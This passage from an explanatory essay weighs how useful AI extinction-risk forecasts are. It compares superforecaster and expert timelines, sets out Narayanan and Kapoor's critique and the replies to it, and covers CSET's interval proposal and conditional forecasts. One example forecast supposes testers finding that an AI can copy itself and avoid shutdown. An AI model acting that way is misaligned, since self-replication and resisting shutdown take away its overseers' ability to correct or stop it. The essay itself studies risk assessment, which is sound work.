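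On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. For AI that outperforms the best professionals in all mainly non-physical work, assuming it comes this century, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Even 2028 may prove too late for eight-hour tasks. By November 2026, METR was reporting time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks, though at the easier standard of 50% success.

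Shared evidence brought the two kinds of forecaster closer together after eight weeks of argument had failed to. They converged on questions about capability and impact, where new results arrive every month and everyone can see them, but there is no comparable stream of results for the probability of extinction.

### Are such probabilities any use to governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters have no sound basis for any of these numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a base rate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid without having seen one hit, because physics relates the size of asteroids to how often they strike. Nobody has a theory like that for AI. Forecasters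 are left with their judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently from their scores which was better. They also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would push the estimates upwards.

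They conclude that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification they could accept, and that a guess is not enough. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The best reply to their argument applies to that recommendation. A precaution might be worth taking if the risk is above 0.1% but wasteful if it is negligible. A government that adopts only policies that make sense at a negligible risk will reject this precaution, just as it would if it were sure the risk was negligible, so it acts on a probability without stating one. A commenter on the essay similarly asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be so uncertain about the risk and yet say that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

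The example of the two forecasters shows only that scores can't separate someone who says 1% from someone who says one in a million. A person who gives 20% to many things that almost never happen will soon have visibly worse scores. The point about base rates still applies, because skill at predicting elections or oil prices may not carry over to predicting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating a median forecast as a measurement. They say that if governments must rely on anyone's forecasts, they should prefer forecasting specialists to AI experts, but the later finding that the two groups were about equally accurate weakens that advice.

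### Something better than one number

In *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests reporting a lower and an upper bound on the probability. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have stars. The probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single figure would hide how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which sides have stars. A wide range represents the uncertainty accurately, but it helps a decision-maker only if the same action is best at both ends.

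Forecasters could also publish conditional probabilities, as the participants in the second study did. A forecast of "0.1%, but 1% if testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown" is more useful than "0.1%" because readers can see what would change the forecaster's mind and by how much. It also makes it harder for the forecaster to explain the finding away later.

A researcher reporting a laboratory result can often give the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the reader. The second study shows why this is harder with AI. Blake and Yael assigned different ratios to the same finding, and the participants who considered very fast economic growth disagreed about whether its ratio was above or below 1. The ratio depends on how each person expects AI to develop, so forecasters would have to publish their reasons along with their ratios.

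People may also be bad at making conditional forecasts. One question concerned a disaster caused by AI that killed at least 10,000 people or cost a billion dollars, followed within three years by one about ten times as large. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on this question, their median risk of existential catastrophe if both disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, below the 25% they had started with. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts during the project because politicians had begun to take notice.

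Rosenberg and colleagues know of little evidence on whether anyone makes this kind of forecast well. Most of their questions resolve by 2030. The researchers could then ask the same 22 people again and check whether their forecasts had changed as they said they would.
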